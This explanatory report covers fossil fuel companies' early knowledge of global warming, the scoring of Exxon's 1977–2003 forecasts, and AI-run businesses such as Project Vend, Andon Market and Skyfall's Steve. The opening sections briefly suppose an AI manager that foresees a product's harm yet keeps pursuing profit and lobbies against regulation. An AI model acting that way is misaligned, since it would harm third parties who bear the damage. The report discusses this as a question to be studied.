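# What Fossil Fuel Companies Knew About Climate Change, How They Resisted Regulation, and Whether AI-Run Firms Would Do the Same

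## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Coal, oil and natural gas are fossil fuels, the carbon-rich remains of ancient plants and other organisms, and people burn them for most of the world's energy. Burning them adds carbon dioxide to the air, which warms the planet. Scientists understood the outline of this by 1900. From the late 1950s they began explaining it to the companies that sold the fuels, built the cars and ran the power stations. A few companies then did their own calculations, and Exxon's scientists were forecasting global warming from 1977. Many companies later paid for publicity that made the science look weaker than it was, and lobbied against laws that would have limited emissions.

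What does a producer do when it can forecast the harm it will cause? The fossil fuel industry is one of the best-documented cases. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to manage small businesses, which raises the question of whether they would behave the same way. An AI manager could forecast the damage from a product far more cheaply than a company laboratory could in the 1970s. It might act on the forecast, or it might keep pursuing profit, with better information about which rules to fight. Some writers on AI make the reverse comparison and describe the fossil fuel industry as already a kind of AI.

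### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a plant earns its owner $10 million a year, and its smoke does $15 million of damage a year to people downwind through doctors' bills, poor harvests and lost work. Overall, the plant leaves the world $5 million worse off each year. The owner's accounts still correctly show a $10 million profit, because the damage falls on people who neither own the plant nor buy from it, and the owner doesn't pay for it. Economists call a production cost that falls on people outside the transaction an externality.

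A filter that stops the smoke would cost 6 a year. With it, the owner would earn 4 and the neighbours would lose nothing, so everyone together would be 4 better off instead of 5 worse off. The owner still prefers to run the plant without the filter, because 10 is more than 4. A charge equal to the damage would change that, because the owner would then lose 5 a year without the filter and still earn 4 with it. A law requiring the filter would have the same result.

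Suppose next that the owner's engineers work out the figure of 15 before anyone else does. The profit is still 10, but the owner now knows that a rule will probably come once outsiders find out, and that it will cost 6 a year. Holding off the rule is therefore worth up to 6 a year to the owner, even though each year of delay costs society as a whole 9. If a publicity campaign that buys a year's delay costs 2, the owner clears 8 that year instead of 4. Foreknowledge is a producer's own evidence, held before regulation, that its product causes serious harm. It can make resistance more profitable by giving the producer a head start.

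None of this forces the owner to pollute. The owner may live downwind, fear a lawsuit, or not want to make people ill. If there are only a few neighbours, they can pay for the filter together, since 6 is much less than 15. That last solution is almost impossible for carbon dioxide, because it mixes through the whole atmosphere and harms everybody, including many people not yet born, and each producer's share of the damage is tiny.

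### How carbon dioxide warms the planet

The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it as infrared radiation, the invisible heat that any warm object gives off. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let both through. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs infrared at certain wavelengths and sends it out again in all directions, including back down. At those wavelengths, infrared escapes to space only from high in the atmosphere, where the air is cold and radiates weakly. Adding carbon dioxide means infrared escapes from even higher, where the air is colder, so less energy leaves the planet than arrives. The surface and lower atmosphere then warm until the two balance again.

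Radiative forcing is the initial change that something such as added carbon dioxide makes to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, now uses a slightly refined version called "effective" radiative forcing. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* defines it to include the adjustments that the climate system makes to the added gas but not the warming of the surface, which is part of the climate's response to the forcing.

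Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The doubling by itself would warm the surface by a little over 1 °C, and feedbacks add the rest. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too, and their effect is the hardest to estimate. Climate scientists' central estimate of the total is about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

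The forcing grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so every doubling adds about the same amount, a little under 4 watts per square metre. Carbon dioxide is now at roughly one and a half times its pre-industrial level, or about 0.58 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1.5). With a sensitivity of 3 °C, the carbon dioxide already in the air would eventually bring about 1.8 °C of warming if it stayed at that level. Because the oceans take up heat slowly, the full warming arrives decades or centuries after the emissions, long after the managers who approved the oil wells have retired.

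A rough forecast of global warming therefore needs only three estimates: how much fuel people will burn, how much of the resulting carbon dioxide will stay in the air (a bit under half, based on past experience), and the climate sensitivity. Oil companies were probably better placed than most university scientists to make the first estimate, because forecasting fuel demand was part of their business.

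### Knowing, keeping silent, spreading doubt, lobbying

People who accuse a company of having "known about climate change" often mean four things at once: that it knew of the harm, kept quiet, spread doubt, and lobbied against limits. A firm can do any one of these without the others, and proving each requires different evidence.

To say that a company knew something is to say that somebody there had the evidence, perhaps a chemist who wrote a memo or a director who read one. A research department can understand a harm thoroughly while the board has barely heard of it, so a historian who wants to show what "the company" knew has to trace the documents from one to the other. Knowing about a harm is also not an offence in itself. The owner of the plant with the smoke might commission a study, get the answer 15, and buy the filter the same week.

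Silence is harder for outsiders to interpret, because a firm that measured the damage and hid the report looks the same as one that never studied it. Only internal files can show the difference, which is why lawsuits, where each side can demand the other's documents, matter so much in this history. A company can also stay silent with its customers while its scientists publish in technical journals that those customers never see.

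Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to delay regulation by making a scientific finding look less certain than the evidence warrants. A trade association can do this without any secret research of its own, because the published science already shows how certain the finding is. Doubt can also be honest, and there was more room for honest doubt in 1965 than in 1995, so how to judge a sceptical statement depends heavily on when it was made.

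Finally, lobbying can be entirely honest. The plant's owner could truthfully tell the legislature that the smoke does 15 of damage and still ask it not to require a filter, on the ground that the plant would close and its workers would lose their jobs. Many people would think this a bad request, but it would be legal and open, and a law against deception would not prohibit it. Similarly, an AI manager trained never to state a falsehood could still write a persuasive letter asking a senator to oppose a regulation.

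### How far companies have gone towards AI management

In this report, an AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the management decisions, rather than only carrying out routine tasks. A retailer that uses AI to predict demand while its managers set the prices does not qualify. *AI is the Strategy* (2025), a paper on business strategy, distinguishes "AI-augmented" firms like this retailer from "autonomous business models", in which algorithms run the business day to day and adapt it as they go. Human owners can still set the goals and limits of an autonomous business. This seems the right place to draw the line, because shareholders of ordinary companies also set goals and leave the rest to managers, and the managers are still considered to run the firm.

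The systems that do this work are AI agents, which take many steps, such as sending messages or editing records, to reach a goal that someone gave them. In *Project Vend*, an early and well-documented trial, Anthropic worked with the startup Andon Labs to let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They told the agent to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers also talked it into giving discounts, and it announced that it would end them but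 brought them back within days.

Andon Labs had similar trouble elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. In the second phase of the office shop, newer models, better tools and a compulsory checking procedure largely ended the loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), and the business spread to New York and London. Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. According to Anthropic, the models' training to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice, which is close to the opposite of the ruthless profit-seeking that people tend to fear.

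During that phase, an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery the following January, and both agents were ready to sign. A colleague then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and the chief executive agent cancelled the deal and apologised. It had not set out to break the law and complied once it learned of it, but only a few hundred dollars were at stake, so it gave up little by cancelling.

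Andon Labs' most ambitious trial is a real shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), it had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 in the bank, a debit card, and an agent named Luna whose mission was to make a profit. Luna found the contractors, advertised the jobs and interviewed the applicants. When a reporter visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna was handling stock, pricing and suppliers while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

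By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate report that appears in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and sales fell well short even of the cost of running the AI. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent built on Google's Gemini, also spent more than it earned at first. It took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves, according to Associated Press reporting cited in Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon Labs hoped that much of the spending was on one-off setup costs.

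It is debatable how much Luna decides. Headlines in August reported that it had fired a worker. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it, so staff at Andon Labs told it to search its records and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and the humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs employs all the shop's workers so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone. These protections are sensible, but they mean that Luna and humans jointly made the most serious management decision of the shop's first months. The experiment is continuing with a stronger model. When KQED published *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* on December 2, the screen on Luna's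 counter named Claude Fable 5.2.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, has come closer to a commercial version. It bought three small online businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge of them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November, using figures the company supplied, that one business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Steve had run the first two for little more than two months, which is too short a time to say much about its management.

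The design is more telling than the results because it includes forecasting. Skyfall AI says that Steve simulates possible actions before taking them, and that each proposal can include a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence. Steve later compares the forecast with what happened. A separate program checks each decision against the owner's rules and then lets it run, lets it run and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. An owner might, for instance, allow refunds of up to $30 without approval. The checks that Skyfall lists cover the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. They don't cover effects on people who are not customers, who are the ones who bear an externality, though an owner could presumably write a rule for that. This omission hardly matters for a small software business, but it would be the main concern for a refinery.

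No large company works this way. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, estimated that this was zero years away for a vending machine business, perhaps two for something like Walmart and five for health care (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has an interest in the answer, because Andon Labs has since announced an agent that it says can run any company. He also conceded that the agents do best in the simplest operations, and the shop that Andon Labs set up to make a profit had not made one by September.

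## Exxon's forecasts of global warming, 1977 to 2003

Exxon, the American oil company that became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999, forecast global warming from 1977 to 2003, but nobody compared all the forecasts with the temperature record until 2023. Most proved accurate, though the earliest, which executives saw in 1977, projected far too much warming. Skyfall AI's agents, by contrast, attach forecasts to business decisions and later compare their own forecasts with what happened.

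### Borrowed forecasts

In July 1977 James Black, a scientific adviser at Exxon's research and engineering company, explained the greenhouse effect to the Exxon Corporation Management Committee. He spoke from slides, without a script, so when people who had missed the talk asked for a copy, he dictated an updated version in 1978 and sent it to a vice president. The talk became widely known after Banerjee, Song and Hasemyer (2015) opened their investigation for the environmental news site InsideClimate News with it.

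*The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978) reported that fossil fuels had raised the carbon dioxide in the air by about 13% since 1850, and that a little over half of human emissions stayed there. It projected that if fuel use grew by 2% a year until 2025 and then declined, the concentration would level off in about a century at twice its 1850 value. Exxon's planning department had independently arrived at a similar path for fuel use. With faster growth, the concentration would reach four or five times the 1850 value by 2075 and still be rising.

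Black based his warming estimates on a climate model by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, in which doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 2 to 3 °C over most of the Earth and by much more near the poles. He told his colleagues that rainfall would shift and that the American corn and wheat belts might move into Canada. Warmer seawater might also get underneath the West Antarctic ice sheet and shrink it, which would raise sea level by part of the seven metres' worth of water the ice holds.

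Black also spent much of the talk on what could be wrong with the predictions. Some biologists thought that forest clearing had released as much carbon dioxide as burning fuel had. Manabe and Wetherald's model held cloud cover fixed and gave the ocean no capacity to store heat. Black called such models primitive, but said that better knowledge might make the predictions worse. He reported the view of an international workshop that mankind had five to ten years to establish the facts before hard decisions about energy became critical. The workshop also thought that it was too early to limit fossil fuels but that governments shouldn't encourage their use.

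This science came from outside Exxon. Black explained that his information came from recent papers and conversations with leading researchers, so competitors could have learned the same things. Exxon then began its own research. Garvey (2019), a chemical engineer whom Exxon hired in July 1978 to help the senior scientist Henry Shaw, told Congress that the company was concerned enough about carbon dioxide to commit to a significant research effort in 1978. Shaw's project used Exxon's oil tankers to measure carbon dioxide in the oceans, because nobody knew how much of the excess the oceans would absorb.

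Over the next three years, Exxon's internal papers combined alarming estimates with advice to wait. In October 1979, Exxon (1979) circulated a summer employee's study of what it would take to control the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The study found that controlling it would mean never using fossil fuels other than oil and gas to an appreciable extent. The covering memo warned of "great uncertainty" in the climate models and advised against major changes in energy use until researchers knew more. In a 1981 position paper, now in the online archive Climate Files, staff expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause about 3 °C of warming and thought the effect would be measurable by 2000. They thought an orderly move to other energy sources was a realistic possibility.

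*Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, filed by ExxonMobil's lawyer in a Massachusetts court in 2020, attached seven of the internal papers, all already online, to show that the state's attorney general had quoted them selectively. In one of them, from December 1980, Shaw and McCall forecast that atmospheric CO2 would double around 2060. They wrote that a new energy technology needs about 50 years to win half of its market, so solar or nuclear power could not displace much fossil fuel before 2030. If that was right, waiting for certainty about warming before developing alternatives would prolong reliance on fossil fuels, though Shaw and McCall did not draw that conclusion.

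Both sides have quoted another of the documents, an August 1981 memo by Roger Cohen, who ran one of Exxon's theoretical laboratories. The attorney general quoted Cohen's warning of effects that might be catastrophic for a "substantial fraction of the earth's population". Anderson quoted the memo's best guess, that observable effects in 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic". The two statements are compatible, since the effects could become catastrophic after 2030.

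### The briefing of 1982

In November 1982 Glaser, Exxon's manager of environmental affairs, sent a long list of managers a briefing titled *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982). Glaser wrote that staff could use it as a basis for discussing the subject with outsiders but were not to distribute it outside Exxon. The briefing contained a technical review by the company's planning division, labelled "proprietary information", which included a forecast that a reader can reproduce with a calculator.

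The planners expected the world to burn oil, gas and coal containing 447 billion tonnes of carbon between 1979 and 2030. They calculated this using a separate carbon factor for each fuel, since coal releases about 1.2 times as much carbon as oil and 1.8 times as much as gas for the same energy. They then assumed that 53.5% of the carbon would stay in the air, the same share as in the past. That came to 239 billion tonnes. About 2.12 billion tonnes raise the carbon dioxide concentration by one part per million (ppm), so the forecast added 113 ppm to the 1979 level of 337 ppm, reaching 450 ppm in 2030. This increase is about 0.42 of a doubling, so at 3 °C per doubling the world would be 1.25 °C warmer in 2030 than in 1979.

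The planners forecast carbon dioxide concentrations of 355, 374 and 409 ppm for 1990, 2000 and 2015. Instruments at Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 354, 370 and 401. The close match was partly luck, because the planners had overestimated emissions in 2000 by about a fifth and left out forest clearing, and the two errors partly cancelled. They also forecast that 2015 would be a little over 0.8 °C warmer than 1979, and the actual rise was between 0.6 and 0.7 °C.

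The planners had a good idea why their table might overstate the warming. It treats the climate as if it responded at once to each year's carbon dioxide, but they noted that the oceans would delay the warming by about 20 years. They ignored the delay again when they estimated how sensitive the climate was. They reasoned that warming should already have been visible in 1979 if a doubling of carbon dioxide caused much more than 3 °C, and that if warming became visible only in 2000, a doubling probably caused less than 2 °C. This gave them a range of 1.3 to 3.1 °C, which they admitted was considerably lower than the accepted 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Ignoring the delay was bound to make the climate look less sensitive than it is, because part of the warming had yet to appear.

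The briefing acknowledged that preventing the warming would require major reductions in fossil fuel use, and that some scientists feared the effects might be irreversible once they were measurable. It nevertheless concluded that it was too early to change energy use, given the uncertainties and the damage to the world's economies, and that serious problems were unlikely before the late 21st century.

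### Exxon's own models

By this time Exxon's scientists were also testing whether warming might be smaller than expected. Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had proposed that extra heat at the equator would mostly evaporate water instead of raising temperatures, which might greatly reduce global warming. As an oil company, Exxon had good reason to hope he was right. Cohen's group put his mechanism into a simple climate model and reported that it limited warming in the tropics, but the polar regions warmed more to compensate, and the global average still fell within the consensus range of 3 °C, plus or minus 1.5.

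Cohen described this result in a September 1982 letter to Exxon's science and technology office. He mentioned a concern that newspapers might distort it because of the company's main business, but reported that a meeting had still favoured continuing the research. The research might affect future energy use, he wrote, and would give Exxon the credentials to speak with authority. He added that the company had an ethical responsibility to let its scientists publish, and that doing otherwise would breach its "ethical credo on honesty and integrity".

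Exxon's scientists also published climate models with academics. Brian Flannery of Exxon and Martin Hoffert of New York University developed a model that included the delay in warming missing from the 1982 table. It treats the ocean as a column in which heat slowly diffuses downwards while cold water rises from below, so the surface warms more slowly than it would without the deep ocean. The US Department of Energy published their study in a 1985 volume, and Flannery described the model to colleagues as "state of the art". In the 1990s Haroon Kheshgi of Exxon and the academic scientists Atul Jain and Donald Wuebbles developed a broader model that calculated the path of carbon through air, sea and land, the chemistry of other greenhouse gases, the forcing, the temperature and the sea level. The forecasts that Supran and colleagues later tested included four from this model, the last two published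 in 2003.

### How to mark a climate forecast

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested every warming forecast they could find in the work of the company's scientists. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and kept the 12 that gave both projected temperatures over time and the carbon dioxide levels or other forcing behind them. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were papers from 1985 to 2003. The 12 documents contained 16 projections, counting each emissions scenario separately. Twelve of the projections came from models that company scientists had built or run, and the other four came from outside scientists.

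Supran and colleagues digitised the curves and compared each one with an average of five temperature records, from the year of the document to 2019 or to the last year of the forecast. They first compared the amount of warming per decade. But a forecast can fail this comparison because its author guessed wrongly how much coal people would burn, which is a mistake about economics more than about climate. So they also compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing, using a standard approximation for the forcing from carbon dioxide:

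forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the later one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the concentration gives a forcing of 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7. Dividing a forecast's warming by its forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming per doubling that it implies over its period. The same calculation works for observed temperatures. The result is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming at the end of the period.

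If the carbon dioxide concentration rises from 450 to 600 ppm, the forcing is 5.35 × ln(600/450), or 1.54 watts per square metre. At a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, the eventual warming is 1.54 ÷ 3.7 × 3, or about 1.25 °C. Supran and colleagues read 1.3 °C for the same increase off the curve in Exxon's 1982 briefing. In 2015, the company's chief executive said that nobody really knew the difference between 450 and 600 ppm.

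The skill score measures how much better a forecast did than assuming no warming, and a perfect forecast scores 100%. If the world warms by 0.18 °C per decade, the assumption of no warming is wrong by 0.18 °C. A forecast of 0.20 °C is wrong by 0.02 °C, 11% as much, so its skill is 89%. A forecast of 0.40 °C is wrong by 0.22 °C, which is worse than assuming no warming, so its skill is about minus 22%.

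In a separate test, a projection passed if it agreed with the observations within the margins of error. The test is easier to pass with wide margins than with narrow ones, and hardest for a single line that has no margins, so the skill scores are the more demanding measure.

### The results

The 16 projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 °C, give or take 0.03. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues scored those 18 in 2020 with the same methods.

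Ten of the 16 projections (63%) agreed with the observations when measured by warming over time. If each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it contains, 10 of 12 (83%) agreed. When measured by forcing, 12 of the 16 projections and 9 of the 12 graphs or tables agreed, both 75%. Of the six projections that failed on warming over time, four forecast too little warming and two too much.

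| Projection | Skill by time | Skill by forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Black's graph, 1977 | −22% | −49% |
| Planners' forecast, 1982 | 82% | 37% |
| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, central emissions | 99% | 89% |
| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, high emissions | 28% | 92% |
| Average of all 16 | 67% | 67% |
| Average of the 12 in-house projections | 72% | 75% |
| Average of 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |

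Hoffert and Flannery's high scenario shows why the forcing comparison matters. They assumed that emissions would rise faster than they did, so they predicted much higher temperatures than occurred, but their model's response to a given forcing was almost exactly right. The 1982 forecast's temperatures were fairly close to what happened, but it assumed 3 °C of warming per doubling of CO2 with no delay, when the observed response so far has been nearer 2 °C.

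Black's 1977 graph was less accurate than a forecast of no warming would have been. He had drawn it from an outside scientist's projection, which applied Manabe and Wetherald's model and assumed carbon dioxide would double by 2050, and it showed warming roughly twice as fast as what occurred. The company's later forecasts were lower and more accurate, so its knowledge became more reliable during the years in which Black had said there was still time to establish the facts.

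Three other forecasts by Exxon scientists were too different to be scored in the same way. Black had also shown the committee a graph on which carbon dioxide produced a "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in the past 150,000 years. Some scientists at the time expected an ice age instead, though papers forecasting cooling made up only about 14% of the climate literature from 1965 to 1977. Supran and colleagues compared the graph with a modern simulation and found that Black had been right to expect warming.

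Exxon's forecast of when people would notice the warming was more exact. Its planners estimated natural variation at about half a degree either way, so warming would have to exceed that to stand out. Their 1982 table projected that 2000 would be 0.45 °C warmer than 1979. Across ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, the median estimate of when the warming would be noticeable was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it could detect a human influence on global temperature.

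Five company studies from 1982 to 2005 addressed the carbon budget, the amount people can emit while keeping warming below a given limit. For a limit of about 2 °C, they implied 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon between 2015 and 2100. A modern estimate is 442 to 651 billion. Supran and colleagues correctly call the company's figures consistent with today's, but a range that wide was very likely to overlap the modern one. At the present rate of roughly 10 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, it equals about 25 to 70 years of emissions. The range was still useful to a company deciding whether to develop an oil field with a 40-year life, because even the top of it would not have allowed the world to burn all its coal, oil and gas.

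### Objections

Exxon borrowed four of the 16 forecasts, including Black's. To answer this objection, Supran and colleagues score the 12 in-house projections separately, and these did slightly better than the full set. They call the company's own models especially skilful, which is generous, because 72% with a margin of 6 points is indistinguishable from the 69% that other scientists managed. The 12 projections also come from only three models, so they are not 12 separate successes. One 1985 model supplied seven of them, and the later model with Jain supplied four. Two of the 18 projections in the comparison group are also on Exxon's list, but leaving them out hardly changes the averages.

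Exxon's borrowing of forecasts matters less if the question is what the company knew, because managers get the same warning from a sound forecast whether they commission it or read someone else's. The borrowing does rule out the idea that Exxon had discovered a secret. Supran and colleagues claim only that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists did.

Five of the 12 documents were papers published in scientific journals, so Exxon was not hiding those forecasts from scientists. They include the latest projections, made when the rest of the world also knew about global warming. The evidence for foreknowledge is therefore in the internal memos of 1977 to 1985. Supran and colleagues' scores for the eight projections in those memos average about 60% by time and 55% by forcing. Without Black's graph, both averages are about 70%. The early private forecasts were therefore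 good from 1980 onwards and poor before that.

The models were simple, but their scores are evidence that they forecast global average temperature well enough to count as knowledge. Every model in the comparison, inside the company and outside it, was a variant of an energy balance model, which tracks heat entering and leaving the planet and does not simulate winds and weather. Some of the success does depend on a coincidence. Several of the forecasts counted only carbon dioxide, leaving out other greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and particles of pollution, which cool it. Over the past 150 years these two effects have roughly cancelled out. Supran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat carbon dioxide alone as a fair approximation.

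ExxonMobil has argued in court that its critics leave out the doubts. Anderson lists many omitted passages, and they are genuine. In 1982 the planners wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, and Cohen told the science office that the consensus was not unanimous. Supran and colleagues reply that the scientists did not particularly emphasise uncertainty, and they point to the error margins, 21% for the company's projections and 16% for the independent ones. That is a fair description of the graphs, but Black gave a whole slide to the uncertainties that limited climate models. The better reply is that these were doubts about how much the Earth would warm and how soon. None of the company's scientists forecast that human-caused warming would not occur, although by 1988 an internal memo on public relations proposed emphasising the uncertainty.

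Doubts persisted inside the company too. In February 1989 Duane Levine, a senior research manager, told Exxon's board of directors in *Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects* (Levine, 1989) that he did not believe science had yet demonstrated an enhanced greenhouse effect. His view was consistent with the forecast that warming would not stand out from natural variation until about 2000. Black had taken the subject to the management committee in 1977, Glaser had sent it to managers across the firm in 1982, and by 1989 it had reached the board.

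Two of the three researchers who scored the forecasts, Supran and Oreskes, have taken sides in the dispute. Both have advised lawyers in climate cases without pay, and Oreskes was once a paid consultant to a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil. They disclosed these interests in the paper and stated that the law firm had played no part in it. Supran called the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's defence, in a statement carried by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). The researchers used a scoring method that other scientists had designed for other models, and they published their data and code. The choice of documents could still have biased the results, because the researchers could test only what journalists had found or the company had released. Further forecasts, better or worse, may remain in the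 company's files. These concerns do not affect the central forecast of 1982, because ExxonMobil's own lawyer filed the table and its figures follow from the planners' fuel estimates, the 53.5% share and 3 °C per doubling.

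## What other oil, coal, car and power companies were told

Exxon was unusual in building its own climate models. Most companies heard about global warming from outsiders, some paid outsiders to study it, and a few employed scientists who worked on it. These differences matter when judging what a company knew. A convention speech shows only that the people in the room were warned. A company that paid for a study at least thought the question was worth some money, and one that made forecasts from its own figures can hardly claim that it never considered the issue.

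### Oil, coal and Ford, 1954 to 1968

In 1954 the geochemist Harrison Brown and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, to fund research on carbon. Plants take up carbon-13 slightly less readily than carbon-12, so fossil fuels, which formed from ancient plants, contain proportionally less of it than air does. Burning them lowers carbon-13's share of the carbon in the air, and tree rings record the change. From early ring measurements, Brown's team told the API that fossil fuels had raised the carbon dioxide in the air by about 5% in a century. *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (Franta, 2018), which brought the proposal to light, puts the true figure at about 4%, with forest clearing and other land use adding about 6% more.

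The API funded the group from 1955, mostly to date rocks, and the group never published its carbon results. In 1957 H. R. Brannon of Humble Oil, now part of ExxonMobil, made a similar estimate of 3.5% and compared it with Brown's. Both men measured a rise that had already happened and did not forecast warming. But letters that surfaced in 2024 show that in November 1954 Caltech also told the Air Pollution Foundation, whose backers included the API and the car makers' association, that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might affect the climate.

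A much blunter warning came in November 1959, when the API and Columbia University held a symposium in New York for the American oil industry's centenary, described in Franta's *On its hundredth birthday in 1959, Edward Teller warned the oil industry*. Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, told the guests that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet enough to "melt the ice cap and submerge New York", words that Supran quoted to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024. The warning was a poor guide for planning, since ice caps take centuries or longer to melt. Oil executives could also have heard an optimistic view of the same emissions that year from a scientist at Shell's chemical company, who expressed it publicly, according to *Utilities Knew* (Anderson, Kasper and Pomerantz, 2017).

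Ford already employed a leading authority on the subject. Gilbert Plass, a physicist who had argued in print that burning fuel was warming the Earth, joined its research staff in 1956 and kept working on carbon dioxide. In 1961 he wrote that annual emissions might grow from 10 billion tons to 50 billion by 2000, and estimated warming of 1.1 °C per century if all the gas stayed in the air. Joselow (2020), in *GM, Ford knew about climate change 50 years ago*, calls this remarkably prescient, because the world has now warmed by a little over 1 °C. The match is partly accidental, because Plass's figure must assume emissions near their level at the time, and they have since roughly quadrupled. At 50 billion tons a year, all of it staying in the air, the concentration would double in about 50 years, which would bring far more than 1.1 °C of warming in a century. Joselow could not establish whether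 Ford's top executives ever heard about Plass's work.

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution, which forecast that the air would hold about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000. Three days later Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, described the report to the association's annual meeting. Without disputing the forecast, he told members that by 2000 the gas might alter the Earth's heat balance enough to cause marked changes in climate. When he also said that "time is running out", he was summing up the whole report, which dealt with pollution of every kind, though DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech* presents the phrase as being about climate. His remarks on carbon dioxide are therefore better evidence of what members were told about climate change.

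The coal industry received much the same message in 1966, in the trade magazine *Mining Congress Journal*. James R. Garvey, president of the industry's research organisation, Bituminous Coal Research, wrote that if carbon dioxide kept accumulating, rising temperatures would melt the polar ice and flood New York and London. (He is not the Garvey who worked on Exxon's tankers.) Young (2019), in *Coal Knew, Too*, thinks the White House report probably prompted the article. An engineer at Peabody Coal replied in the same issue that the industry was "buying time" before stricter air pollution rules arrived. He probably meant rules on smoke and sulphur rather than climate policy, since nobody was then proposing limits on carbon dioxide.

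By 1968 the API had a review of air pollutants that it had commissioned from Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute. They found that fossil fuels were the best explanation for the rising carbon dioxide, and warned that a large enough warming could melt ice caps and raise the seas, according to the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group that made the study public in 2016. Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar* adds that they thought the gas deserved as much concern as smog and soot. Robinson and Robbins made no new climate calculations and described their pages on carbon dioxide as a brief review of current thinking. The National Petroleum Council, through which oil executives advise the US government, still called their work a "careful study" by eminent scientists in 1972.

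### Power companies

Electric utilities burned much of America's coal, and the government warned them about it. In June 1968 Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, spoke to the annual convention of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. He repeated the forecast of a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide and said the effects might be catastrophic, though the scientific basis for prediction was still very weak. Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, raised the problem at the 1969 convention. In 1971 Carroll Wilson of MIT told the utilities that climate models were so primitive because "no one has cared", and that a decision to limit fossil fuels would have enormous implications for the industry.

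That month the utilities included the effects of carbon dioxide in their research plan for the rest of the century. The plan set aside $1.5 million, to be spent from 1976 to 2000, for carbon dioxide, electromagnetic fields and other long-term effects of power plants together. The whole programme averaged $1.1 billion a year, so this was about one dollar in every 20,000. Anderson and colleagues treat the inclusion of carbon dioxide as a sign that the industry took the matter seriously, but the small budget suggests otherwise.

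The industry's new research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), went further. In July 1977 Cyril Comar, its director of environmental assessment, told Congress that if the climate problem proved to be of major concern, "fossil fuel combustion will be essentially unacceptable". In October a colleague answered a senior vice president's question about the problem in a one-page memo. It cited one Princeton model's estimate of 2 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and estimates of 0.7 to 9.6 degrees from other models.

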